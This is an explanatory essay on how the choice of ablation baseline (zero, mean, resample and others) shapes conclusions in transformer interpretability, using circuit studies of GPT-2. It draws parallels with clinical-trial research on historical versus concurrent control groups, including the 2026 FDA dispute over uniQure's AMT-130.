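# Choosing Ablation Baselines in Neural Network Interpretability, with Evidence from Clinical Control Groups

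## What an ablation experiment compares

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network does. Researchers disable the part, run the network again and measure how its behaviour changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal computations. The later stages of the computation still need a list of numbers in place of the disabled part's output, so the experimenter has to supply one. The experimenter can use zeros, the part's average output, or its output on some other input. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same part.

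Medicine has a similar problem. To learn what a treatment does, researchers must compare treated patients with other patients. For about fifty years, they have argued over whether those can be past patients or must receive care at the same time as the treated group. In the process, they have gathered a good deal of evidence on how the choice of comparison group changes a study's conclusion. Interpretability researchers have only begun to collect such evidence about ablation.

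### The residual stream

Most ablation work on language models studies transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which then transforms the vector at each position separately.

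Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of how these components communicate. Each one takes its input from a shared vector and adds its output back to it. They named this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out in full. For a network of twelve layers it comes to:

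h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, a₁ is the output of the first layer's attention heads, and m₁ is the output of its MLP block. Each a is a sum with one term per head. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

An ablation overwrites one term of this sum. The earlier terms keep their values, and the network recomputes everything later from the altered total. The ablation therefore affects the output both directly and through later components that take the altered sum as input.

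The network rescales the summed contributions in the stream before each component uses them, a step called layer normalisation. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, researchers can treat this step as multiplication by a constant and still treat the stream as a sum of contributions. But the constant depends on the contents of the stream, so an ablation that changes the stream a lot also changes the weight of every other contribution.

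A coding error can also make an ablation remove the wrong thing. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer through one shared projection. Overwriting "head 5" after this projection removes a mixture of output from every head in the layer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared it with the correct version on a word-copying task. The head-by-head effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

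### The indirect object task

A small task called indirect object identification has become the standard test case. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader expects "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated thousands of such sentences from fifteen templates and tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes them. This model has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, twelve in each of twelve layers, and is tiny by present standards.

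A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that match each step. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that make the correct name less likely, which matters for the choice of metric.

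### The ablation gap and how to measure it

The result of an ablation is a difference between two runs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as:

Δ(M, A) = P(M with A ablated) − P(M)

M is the network, A is the component, and P is a measure of performance averaged over many inputs. This difference is the ablation gap. Li and Janson use a loss (an error score) for P, so a positive gap means damage; if higher scores are better, the subtraction is reversed. They also compute the loss against the unablated network's predictions instead of the correct answers, so an ablation that happened to fix one of the network's errors would count as damage, though it would count as an improvement if measured against the correct answers.

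Four metrics account for most of the literature:

| Metric | On the running example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the share of prompts on which "Mary" is the top prediction |
| Log-probability | log p(Mary) |
| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) |
| KL divergence | Σ p(t) · log[p(t)/q(t)] over all tokens t, where p is the unablated network's prediction and q the ablated network's |

Different metrics can give quite different impressions of the same network, even before any ablation. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name to the other one on 99.3% of prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the average probability of the correct name is only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The accuracy is probably lower than 99.3%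 because "Mary" has to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, including "the" and "a", and not just "John".

Accuracy is a poor measure of which components contribute to a task, even though it is the natural measure of whether a network can do the task. It changes only when the top prediction changes. Huang reports that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on a simple addition task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, and an ablation could remove much of the model's confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer was −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying, so an ablation could still change it on both tasks.

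Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a threshold metric such as accuracy is misleading even in the middle of its range. Many components usually contribute a little each, but accuracy credits only the one that moves the answer past the threshold. They recommend a continuous metric for exploratory work, and trust logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and logits are close to a linear function of it. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" therefore adds about 1 regardless of what the other heads do. By contrast, the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

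Measuring probability can also miss harmful components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran the experiment in reverse by giving GPT-2 small an altered sentence with a different answer, replacing one head's output with its output from the original sentence, and measuring how far the original answer recovered. That answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered run. A head that works against the answer could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, and using probability they detected only one of the two harmful heads they found with logit difference.

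Logit difference can change when only the wrong answer's logit has moved, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. It also doesn't detect components that raise both names' logits equally, which is useful for studying how the network picks between names but a drawback for studying how it predicts that a name comes next. KL divergence covers the whole prediction and counts a change in either direction as a departure from the original, but it also includes many changes unrelated to the task.

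### Three things called a baseline

Papers use the word "baseline" for three different things, and an experiment in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) contains all three. Researchers took Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and disabled the five attention heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The first baseline is the unablated run, whose score is the reference for measuring the drop. The second is the replacement value. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, while replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%, a difference well within the spread between repetitions. The third is a control ablation, in which disabling five randomly chosen heads lowered performance by about 6%, give or take 6.

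Each comparison guards against a different mistake. If the researchers had tried only zeros, the zeros themselves, rather than the loss of those heads, might have caused most of the drop. Without the random heads, they couldn't have known whether disabling any five heads would do as much harm. A stricter control disturbs the network at the same place and by the same amount, but without the component's content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this control, called a size-matched null, to an image-recognition network. Separate names prevent much confusion: "unablated run" for the first, "control ablation" for the third, and "baseline" for only the replacement value.

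Five baselines are in common use:

- Zero ablation: a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation: the component's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation: its output on a paired input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end.
- Optimal ablation: the constant that harms performance least, which researchers find by numerical search.

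The same term can refer to different ablation methods in different papers. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for replacement with a value from a paired input, while Li and Janson use it for replacement with an independent random draw.

### Knockout tests and keep-only tests

Researchers usually go beyond single components and look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together carry out one task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for identifying indirect objects has 26 attention heads, each active only at certain token positions.

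Researchers can test such a proposal by ablation in two ways. In a knockout test, they ablate the components in the circuit and expect performance to fall, which would suggest that the components are necessary. In a keep-only test, they ablate everything outside the circuit and expect performance to persist, which would suggest that the components are sufficient. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

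Redundancy is the usual reason that knockout and keep-only tests disagree. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over the copying. That knockout alone would make the name movers look nearly irrelevant. A keep-only test can instead miss a duplicate circuit. If a network contains two circuits that can each do the task, a researcher who keeps only one will see that performance holds up and may never look for the other.

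The score in a keep-only test is the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full network's performance that the circuit keeps. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the formula for logit difference:

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit alone ÷ logit difference of the full network) × 100%

The indirect object circuit's faithfulness was 3.10 ÷ 3.56, or 87%, under mean ablation. Faithfulness can exceed 100%, for instance when a circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, and it can be negative when the circuit gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one.

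The baseline matters much more in a keep-only test than in the ablation of a single head. When the circuit contains 26 of 144 heads, the other 118 run on replacement values at once. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLP blocks, so their 87% measures what the chosen heads can do with every MLP block still working. Miller and colleagues later showed that the figure also depends heavily on how the other heads are ablated.

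### The vocabulary of clinical trials

In a clinical trial, the treatment is the intervention researchers want to assess, such as a drug, an operation or a device. Many patients get better without it, so improvement among treated patients is weak evidence that the treatment works. Researchers also need a control group of people who do not receive the treatment, whose outcomes indicate what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

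A historical control is a group of patients treated earlier or elsewhere, whose results are already on file. Using one costs little and lets every new patient have the new treatment, but diagnosis, nursing and the choice of patients may all have changed in the meantime. A concurrent control is a group that researchers enrol and follow over the same period as the treated group. This removes differences between periods, but the people in the two groups may still differ, since doctors might steer their healthier patients towards the new treatment. Randomisation prevents this by assigning treatments at random. Any remaining difference between the groups at the start is then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate its likely size.

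A sham control is a concurrent control that undergoes the procedure without the part thought to work. In a sham operation, the surgeon might give the anaesthetic and make the incision but leave out the repair. Both groups then have the anaesthetic, the wound and the expectation of getting better, so a difference in outcome suggests that the repair had an effect.

The right control depends on the estimand, the exact quantity that a comparison estimates. A trial of surgery against no surgery estimates the effect of the whole experience, including the patient's expectations, while a trial of surgery against a sham operation estimates the effect of the repair alone. Both estimates may be correct even if they differ widely.

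Ablation experiments have estimands too, although papers rarely use the word. On the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next. They recommend mean ablation for those who take that for granted and want to know only how the network picks the right name. Two researchers who measured "the importance of a head" in these two ways could get different answers without either making a mistake.

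## What medicine found about historical and concurrent controls

*Randomized versus historical controls for clinical trials* (Sacks, Chalmers and Smith, 1982) is the best-known comparison of the two approaches. It covers six therapies that other researchers had tested both against past patients and in randomised trials. Of the 56 trials with historical controls, 44 (79%) favoured the therapy, compared with 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

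Sacks and colleagues also compared the treated and control groups separately. Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial, but the historical controls fared worse than the randomised ones. Most of the apparent benefit in the historically controlled trials therefore came from the choice of control group. Many randomised trials of the period were also too small to detect a real benefit. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, advised that a trial of a treatment that prevents a third of deaths should run until about 200 patients have died, which few trials did. Small trials give noisy results, but that noise does not explain why control patients fared consistently worse in one design than in the other.

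By then, medical researchers were already abandoning historical controls. *The Clinical Trial* reports that 22% of the therapeutic trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974 used historical controls and 27% were randomised. In 1979, none of the journal's 35 trials used historical controls and 57% were randomised, though 29% still had no control group.

### Where the bias comes from

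Patient selection is the most direct source of bias. Doctors testing a new treatment may leave out patients who seem too old or too ill, while the records of past patients include everyone. If 20 of 50 patients would die without the treatment, leaving out four of those 20 lowers the death rate from 40% to 35% even if the treatment has no effect. Other doctors may also start referring different kinds of patients to a hospital once it becomes known for a new therapy.

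As a partial check for this, Peto and colleagues suggested comparing only the patients in each group who were still alive after six months. If the new treatment's advantage disappears, it probably came from excluding the acutely ill. The check is no use for treatments that work mainly in the first few months.

Selection can also bias a trial whose controls are concurrent. Chalmers and colleagues showed this in *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983), using 145 papers on heart attack treatments. They sorted the papers by how the researchers had assigned patients, then counted statistically significant differences between the treated and control groups in factors that affect prognosis and, separately, in death rates.

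| Assignment | Papers | Prognostic factor unbalanced | Death rates differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and concealed from recruiting doctors | 57 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Random, but doctors may have known the next assignment | 45 | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Not random | 43 | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Even if no treatment had any effect, about 5% of trials would show a significant difference in death rates by chance, and the rate in trials with concealed randomisation is not far above that. The middle row is more worrying because those researchers did randomise, but a doctor who can guess the next assignment can delay or turn away a patient who seems wrong for it.

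Improvements in general care are another source of bias, one that arises without a decision by anyone in the trial. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) lists better antibiotics, better blood products, and changes in surgery and radiotherapy among the things that can improve the outlook for children with cancer. Current patients benefit from all of these, so comparing them with past patients makes the new drug look more effective than it is.

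Changes in diagnosis can improve survival figures even when no patient lives longer. If doctors find a cancer a year earlier, survival measured from diagnosis rises by a year even if the patient dies on the same date. Better scans can also raise survival rates by moving patients from one stage to another, which is called stage migration. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with early-stage cancer survive, as do 20 of 100 with late-stage cancer. A new scanner then finds hidden spread in 20 of the early-stage patients, 10 of whom will survive, and doctors reclassify them as late-stage. Early-stage survival is now 70 of 80, or 88%, and late-stage survival is 30 of 120, or 25%. Both rates have gone up, although the same 100 people out of 200 survive. A researcher who compared new early-stage patients with old ones would find an eight-point improvement that treatment did not cause.

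Measurement can differ too. Past patients may have had less frequent check-ups, a different definition of recovery or less complete follow-up. In a concurrent trial, researchers can have outcomes scored by someone who doesn't know which treatment each patient received. They can't do this for patients whose doctors scored them years earlier. Peto and colleagues were particularly wary of subjective outcomes, such as whether a tumour has stopped progressing.

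### How large the bias can be

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these changes by comparing groups that received the same treatment at different times. Peto and colleagues describe 19 such comparisons that the statistician Stuart Pocock collected. In each, the same hospitals had run two consecutive trials in the same cancer and used one treatment in both. If nothing else had changed, about four of the 19 comparisons should have given a p-value below 0.2, and fewer than one a p-value below 0.02. The actual numbers were ten and three. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical evidence for general readers, probably describes the same collection, and reports that death rates under identical treatment ranged from 24% lower to 46% higher.

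Moroz and colleagues estimated the bias from using historical controls in childhood cancer trials by comparing the forecast result for the control group with the actual result in 48 randomised comparisons. Planners make this forecast before a randomised trial starts, usually from the results of past patients, because they need it to decide how many patients to recruit. If they had run a study with historical controls instead, the forecast would have served as the control result.

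In 73% of the trials, the control group did better than forecast. The average difference was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.0), but individual control groups ranged from 23 points worse than forecast to 34 points better. The new treatments had a median advantage of 2.0 points over the actual control groups and 6.5 points over the forecasts.

Part of this spread is chance. A typical trial recruited about 220 patients, so its control group had around 110, and a survival rate of 60% measured in a group that size can easily be off by nine points in either direction. Chance does not explain why the average error was above zero, though planners' forecasts may be more pessimistic than a carefully matched group of past patients would have been. Adding 3.8 points to every historical control would not fix the problem, because the error in any single trial may be much larger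 or have the opposite sign. The error also did not shrink over the decades, and its correlation with year of publication was only −0.07.

Peto and colleagues concluded from this kind of evidence that the chance of a substantial hidden difference between past and present patients is at least 5 or 10%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment does nothing. If hidden differences alone produce such results 5% of the time, no historically controlled study can have a true p-value below 0.05, even if the calculated one is lower.

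### The case for using past patients

Some later evidence seems to contradict this. Benson and Hartz, in *A comparison of observational studies and randomized, controlled trials* (2000), gathered 136 reports on 19 treatments. For each treatment, they compared the combined result of the observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, with that of the randomised trials. The observational estimate fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the randomised one for only 2 of the 19 treatments. Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, in *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy* (1989), had also found similar average gains across most designs in 113 reports, except that non-randomised controlled trials that assigned therapies in sequence favoured the new therapy more.

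However, many observational studies compare patients who received different treatments in the same years, so their controls are concurrent rather than historical. The main remaining danger is that doctors chose different treatments for different kinds of patients. Benson and Hartz give good evidence that researchers can often handle this danger, but their result is little evidence about whether patients from ten years ago make a fair comparison. A confidence interval can also be wide enough to contain two quite different estimates.

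A stronger argument for historical controls is that some effects are too large for bias to explain. Peto and colleagues accepted that comparison with past patients may be enough when a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. In a quarter of the childhood cancer trials, the control group beat its forecast by 10 points or more. A bias of that size in a comparison with past patients could account for most of the 15-point improvement that planners typically hoped to find, but not for most of a 70-point improvement.

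Rare diseases are the hardest case because there may be too few patients for a good randomised trial. Brard, Hampson and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, studied the plans for Sarcome-13, a trial of the drug mifamurtide in osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. The organisers could expect to recruit 105 patients in three years. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a 45% cut in the rate of relapse or death, but they thought a cut that large was very optimistic. Their chance of detecting a more realistic 21% cut was only 33%, even with a looser significance threshold than usual.

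Moroz and colleagues think researchers give up on randomisation too easily, and the 48 comparisons they found show that it is often possible in childhood cancer. But for five of the fifteen cancers in their search, including retinoblastoma, they found no usable comparison.

Peto and colleagues held that a doctor who is already convinced that a treatment works cannot ethically randomise patients and has to use historical controls. For less certain researchers who still wanted a comparison with past patients, they proposed randomly assigning two patients to the new treatment for every one in the control group. Most patients then receive the new treatment, and sceptics still have a randomised comparison. A 65:35 split reduces statistical power only modestly, by about as much as discarding 9% of the patients.

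They also recommended historical data as a check on randomised trials. If a new treatment looks better only because its randomised controls did much worse than similar patients usually do, the result is probably due to chance.

### Combining old and new controls

In a hybrid trial, researchers randomise a small concurrent control group and add past patients to it. Pocock set out when this is reasonable in *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (1976). He gave six conditions:

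- The past patients received the same precisely defined treatment as the new controls.
- They took part in a recent study with the same rules for eligibility.
- Researchers evaluated their outcomes in the same way.
- The two groups are similar in the patient characteristics that matter.
- The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
- Nothing else gives reason to expect different results, such as much faster recruitment in one study.

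These conditions lower the risk but don't remove it. In each of the 19 pairs of trials that Pocock collected, the two trials shared a treatment, a disease and a set of hospitals, but in many pairs the results still differed by more than chance would explain.

Wied, Posch and Hilgers (2024), in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, give a formula for what happens when old and new controls differ. In words, it is:

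apparent effect = true effect + ω × (average outcome of new controls − average outcome of old controls)

Here ω is the weight of the old controls in the combined group, and higher outcomes are better. With simple pooling, ω is the old controls' share of all control patients. Suppose a trial has 50 new controls and adds 100 old ones, so ω is two thirds. If the new controls do six points better because general care has improved, a useless treatment will seem to add four points. If the old controls do better instead, pooling will hide part of a real benefit.

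Adding more past patients makes this worse. The weight ω approaches 1, so the treatment estimate includes nearly the whole difference, and the larger sample makes the estimate look more precise. A useless treatment is then more likely to pass a significance test.

Statisticians have responded by giving old data less weight. One method, the power prior, works through the likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of an unknown quantity fits the data. Brard and colleagues write the combined result as:

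posterior ∝ L(new data) × L(old data)^α × initial prior

The exponent α ranges from 0, where the old patients have no influence, to 1, where each counts as much as a new one. At 0.5, the 165 past patients available to the Sarcome-13 team would count for roughly 80. Brard and colleagues fixed α in advance because in a small trial researchers can't tell a real difference between old and new controls from random variation. They found that old data improved power and accuracy when the old and new controls matched, but risked bias and even a loss of power when they didn't.

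Other methods let the new data determine the weight given to the old controls. In test-then-pool, researchers first test whether the old and new controls differ, and combine them unless the difference is significant. But a small control group rarely gives a significant difference, even when a real one exists. In a design by Wied and colleagues, researchers instead add the old controls only if the data show that the difference is smaller than a margin set beforehand. Otherwise they go on randomising new patients. This keeps false positives within 5% overall, but at least half of the full randomised sample has to enrol before the test, and the maximum size is larger than that of an ordinary trial. Wied and colleagues recommend the design only for exceptional situations.

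### Choosing the controls after seeing their results

All of these methods start from a given set of past patients, but someone has to choose that set, usually after the results are published. Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, simulated what happens when the results influence the choice. (External controls are patients from outside the trial, past or present.) They give an example with three earlier trials, in which 15%, 20% and 25% of control patients responded. A planner who expects about 20% might drop the third trial, perhaps because its patients seemed a little different. The average then falls from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new treatment look 2.5 percentage points better.

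The main simulation had eight past trials with 30 control patients each, and a new trial with 60 patients. Old and new controls came from the same distribution, with an average response rate of about 20%, so any harm could come only from the choice of trials. The researchers combined the data with a robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, which gives old controls less weight when they conflict with new ones. They then repeated the simulation with response rates that rose gradually from about 14% in the oldest trial. The significance threshold allowed 2.5% false positives.

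| Past trials included | False positives | False positives with time trend | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% | 39% |
| All eight | 2.6% | 4.0% | 53% |
| All but the one with the best outcome | 3.5% | 5.3% | 57% |
| Only those with a response of 20% or less | 5.3% | 6.5% | 61% |
| The set most likely to give a significant result | 6.2% | 7.3% | 60% |

Using all eight past trials greatly increased power with almost no drawback, provided that nothing had changed over time. Picking the most favourable set of past trials more than doubled the false positives and exaggerated the benefit by about three percentage points. The method's built-in safeguard could not prevent this, because it can only compare the new controls with the past trials it is given. The problem was worst when there were many small past trials to choose from, and milder when the new trial was large.

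Chiam and colleagues then reanalysed a real trial of secukinumab, a drug for ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine). Fourteen of the 24 treated patients responded, as did one of the six on placebo. Only three of the placebo patients reached the six-week assessment, and the analysis counted the other three as failures. Using the trial's data alone, the probability that the drug was better than placebo was 95.9%, below the 97.5% threshold. Adding placebo patients from all eight earlier trials raised the probability to 99.4%, with an estimated benefit of 34 percentage points. Adding only those from the most favourable of the eight gave an estimate of 44 points, about a third higher, but did not change the conclusion about whether the drug works.

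They recommend that researchers write down the selection rules without using past outcomes, list every study they considered, and fix the final set before the new trial begins. Researchers should also report how the result changes when they leave out each past study in turn. Adjusting for differences between patients, such as age, is worthwhile but does not correct for choosing past studies based on their outcomes.

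### Non-concurrent controls in platform trials

A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared control group, and treatments can join or leave while it runs. When a treatment joins late, the control patients who have already been through the trial are its non-concurrent controls. They satisfy most of Pocock's conditions, since the hospitals, entry rules and measurements are usually the same, but they still come from an earlier period.

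Suppose a trial starts with drug A and a control group in year one and adds drug B in year two. In year one, 20 of 100 control patients recover. Care then improves, and 30 of another 100 control patients recover in year two. Drug B does nothing, so 30% of its patients recover as well. Comparing them with the year-two controls correctly shows no effect, but comparing them with all 200 controls, 25% of whom recovered, makes the drug seem to raise the recovery rate by five percentage points.

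Statisticians can correct for this by including the period in the analysis. Because drug A was given in both years, they can use year one to estimate the gap between drug A and the control treatment, then subtract that gap from drug A's results in year two. This gives a second estimate of how control patients do in year two, which they can combine with the estimate from that year's own control patients. The correction assumes that the gap stays the same from year to year. It fails if, for instance, better general care helps patients on drug A more than it helps control patients, or a virus becomes resistant to drug A.

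### What regulators accept

Regulators allow external controls only in exceptional cases. The main international guideline on control groups, ICH E10, comes from a council of regulators and drug companies that sets common standards. Chiam and colleagues quote it as accepting external controls "only in limited circumstances", typically when the expected effect is large and clearly due to the treatment, and doctors know well how the disease develops without it. They also cite a review of 37 guidance documents that mention external or non-concurrent controls. In these documents, the most common circumstances for using external controls are rare diseases and disease-specific concerns, followed by large effects and ethical concerns.

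The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on externally controlled trials in 2023. Like E10, it requires researchers to choose the source of the controls before they compare outcomes. In 2025, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published a draft that requires companies to specify the external group in advance and lock it. E20, a draft ICH guideline on adaptive trials, also calls for justification in advance. The FDA has also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, including how to find and review past data for a prior. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has held workshops on external controls and on Bayesian statistics, and plans a paper on the latter. Chiam and colleagues note that regulators still offer little specific advice on adding past patients to a randomised control group.

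### The dispute over AMT-130

The FDA's handling of one gene therapy in 2026 shows how unsettled these standards are. The therapy, AMT-130, is for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease. Surgeons put it into the brain in a single operation, and it is meant to reduce production of the protein that damages brain cells. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, a scientist's account for patients, says that about 40 people joined the first part of the trial. Some had a sham operation, but many of them became eligible for the real treatment after a year, so few concurrent controls remained for later years.

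The developer, uniQure, drew its comparison group from Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with Huntington's disease without treating them. It selected people similar to the trial's patients by propensity score, which estimates how likely a person is to belong to the treated group, given their measured characteristics. In September 2025, uniQure reported that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly over three years than the matched group.

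In March 2026 the FDA told uniQure it could not accept this comparison as the main evidence. The agency strongly recommended a randomised trial with sham surgery, according to a company letter in the Huntington's Disease Association's *UniQure has released an announcement about their progress with the FDA* (2026). The company maintained that the agency had previously agreed to its approach, but a senior FDA official disputed this, according to AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service.

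*FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial*, in Manufacturing Chemist, reports two scientific objections from the official, who spoke anonymously. The first was that people in Enroll-HD can't have a placebo effect, because they don't believe they may have had a new treatment. The second was that comparisons with the two control groups gave different results. At 12 months, a subset of treated patients did no better than the small sham group, but the comparison with external patients showed a benefit. The second objection is harder to dismiss, though a comparison with so small a group could easily miss a real effect.

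The agency changed its position in June. Boggs, in *Flexibility restored?*, reported that it would accept the three-year data for an accelerated application, a route that allows early approval while a further trial confirms the benefit. The evidence was essentially the same as in March. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, connected the change to the departures of the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and of Vinay Prasad, who had overseen gene therapies.

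In September, uniQure (2026) published new results that used an updated set of 1,337 matched Enroll-HD patients as the comparison group. The main measure was a score that combines movement, thinking and everyday functioning.

| High-dose patients | External control | Slowing of decline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, at three years | Updated | 80% | 0.005 |
| 12, at four years | Updated | 44% | 0.144 |
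| 12, at four years | Earlier version | 54% | 0.041 |

At four years, the result was statistically significant with one version of the database but not with the other. uniQure argues that the updated version understates the benefit, because 53% of the control data were missing by then and the people who dropped out had been declining faster than those who stayed. External controls can also be biased against a treatment, so the objection is reasonable. But uniQure ran the comparison with the earlier version post hoc, and choosing between control groups at that stage carries much the same risk as the selection that Chiam and colleagues simulated.

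Missing data also explain only part of the weaker result. The control group's score fell by 1.39 points in three years and 1.61 in four, so it declined unusually little in the fourth year. If it had kept falling at its earlier average pace, it would have lost about 1.85 points in four years, and the slowing would have been about 51%. Most of the drop from 80% came from the treated patients, who lost an average of 0.28 points by three years and 0.90 by four. The two analyses don't cover the same number of patients, so this comparison is rough.

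HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA accepted the application for review in November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. The application did not include the four-year results. uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial with about 200 participants. Two thirds will receive AMT-130 and the rest will receive standard care. These controls will be concurrent, but the objection about the placebo effect will still apply because they will not have an operation.

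## Zero and mean ablation

Without a sham operation, uniQure's planned trial will measure the combined effect of the therapy and of having had surgery. Zero ablation similarly combines two effects, because it removes both a component's response to the input and whatever the component contributes on every input. Mean ablation removes only the response, but the experimenter must choose which inputs to average over, and that choice can change the result.

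### The constant part and the varying part

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, split a component's output on an input x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over the reference set, and δ(x) is the amount by which its output on x differs from that average. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with μ, which removes only δ(x).

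Because μ is the same for every input, only δ(x) can carry information about the input. A large ablation gap under mean ablation therefore suggests that the network uses the component's response to the input. A large gap under zero ablation might have the same cause, or the network might just need μ.

Suppose a component outputs a single number, 9 when the answer is "Mary" and 11 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. Mean ablation replaces the number with its average, 10, so later layers lose the distinction between the names but still receive a value within their usual range. Zero ablation changes the number by 9 or 11, about five times the difference between the two original values. If the network then fails, that is only weak evidence that it was using the distinction, because the size of the change could have caused the failure.

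In general, the average squared size of the change is:

- zero ablation: ‖μ‖² + average of ‖δ(x)‖²
- mean ablation: average of ‖δ(x)‖²

These are 101 and 1 in the example. By this measure, the mean is closer to the component's outputs than any other constant. It may still not be the least harmful constant, because the network can be much more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same size.

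Each method can change a component's output on inputs where the other leaves it unchanged. If a component writes the same large vector on every input, mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation may severely degrade the network's performance. If a component outputs zero on most inputs and is active on only a few, zero ablation has no effect on most inputs, but mean ablation adds a little false activity to each of them.

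García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that each method corresponds to a way of shrinking a network. Zero-ablating a component is equivalent to deleting it, and mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a bias term, a fixed vector that the network adds whatever the input. They tried both methods in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Working backwards from the last layer, they permanently removed any component whose ablation raised the KL divergence by less than a set threshold.

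Zero ablation could remove at most about 20% of the parameters (excluding the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy. This left all the MLP blocks but only two of the 144 attention heads. On this task, nearly all the heads could be replaced with their constant mean outputs, but not with zeros, without losing accuracy.

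### Why zero is not a neutral value

Ordinary training does not make a zero output mean that a signal is absent. Training adjusts all the weights together while every component is active, so later layers adapt to a residual stream that includes every component's average output. Setting a component's output to zero removes its average, which can produce a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. If the average is large, removing it will also change how layer normalisation scales the rest of the stream.

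The result of zero ablation can even depend on a detail that has no effect on the network's behaviour. In GPT-2, each attention head's output includes a fixed vector, because the head adds a bias to the values it moves and its attention weights sum to one. The layer then adds another bias to the combined output of its heads. A researcher could move a head's fixed vector into the layer's bias without changing the network's output on any input. Zero-ablating the head would then no longer remove that vector, so the measured gap could change. Mean ablation would give the same result in both versions, because the head's average would shift by the same amount as its output.

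### Massive activations

The difference is easiest to see in a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a "massive activation" as an entry that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times larger than the median entry. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among roughly 40,000 entries at a given layer. These always occurred in the same two dimensions of the vector, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

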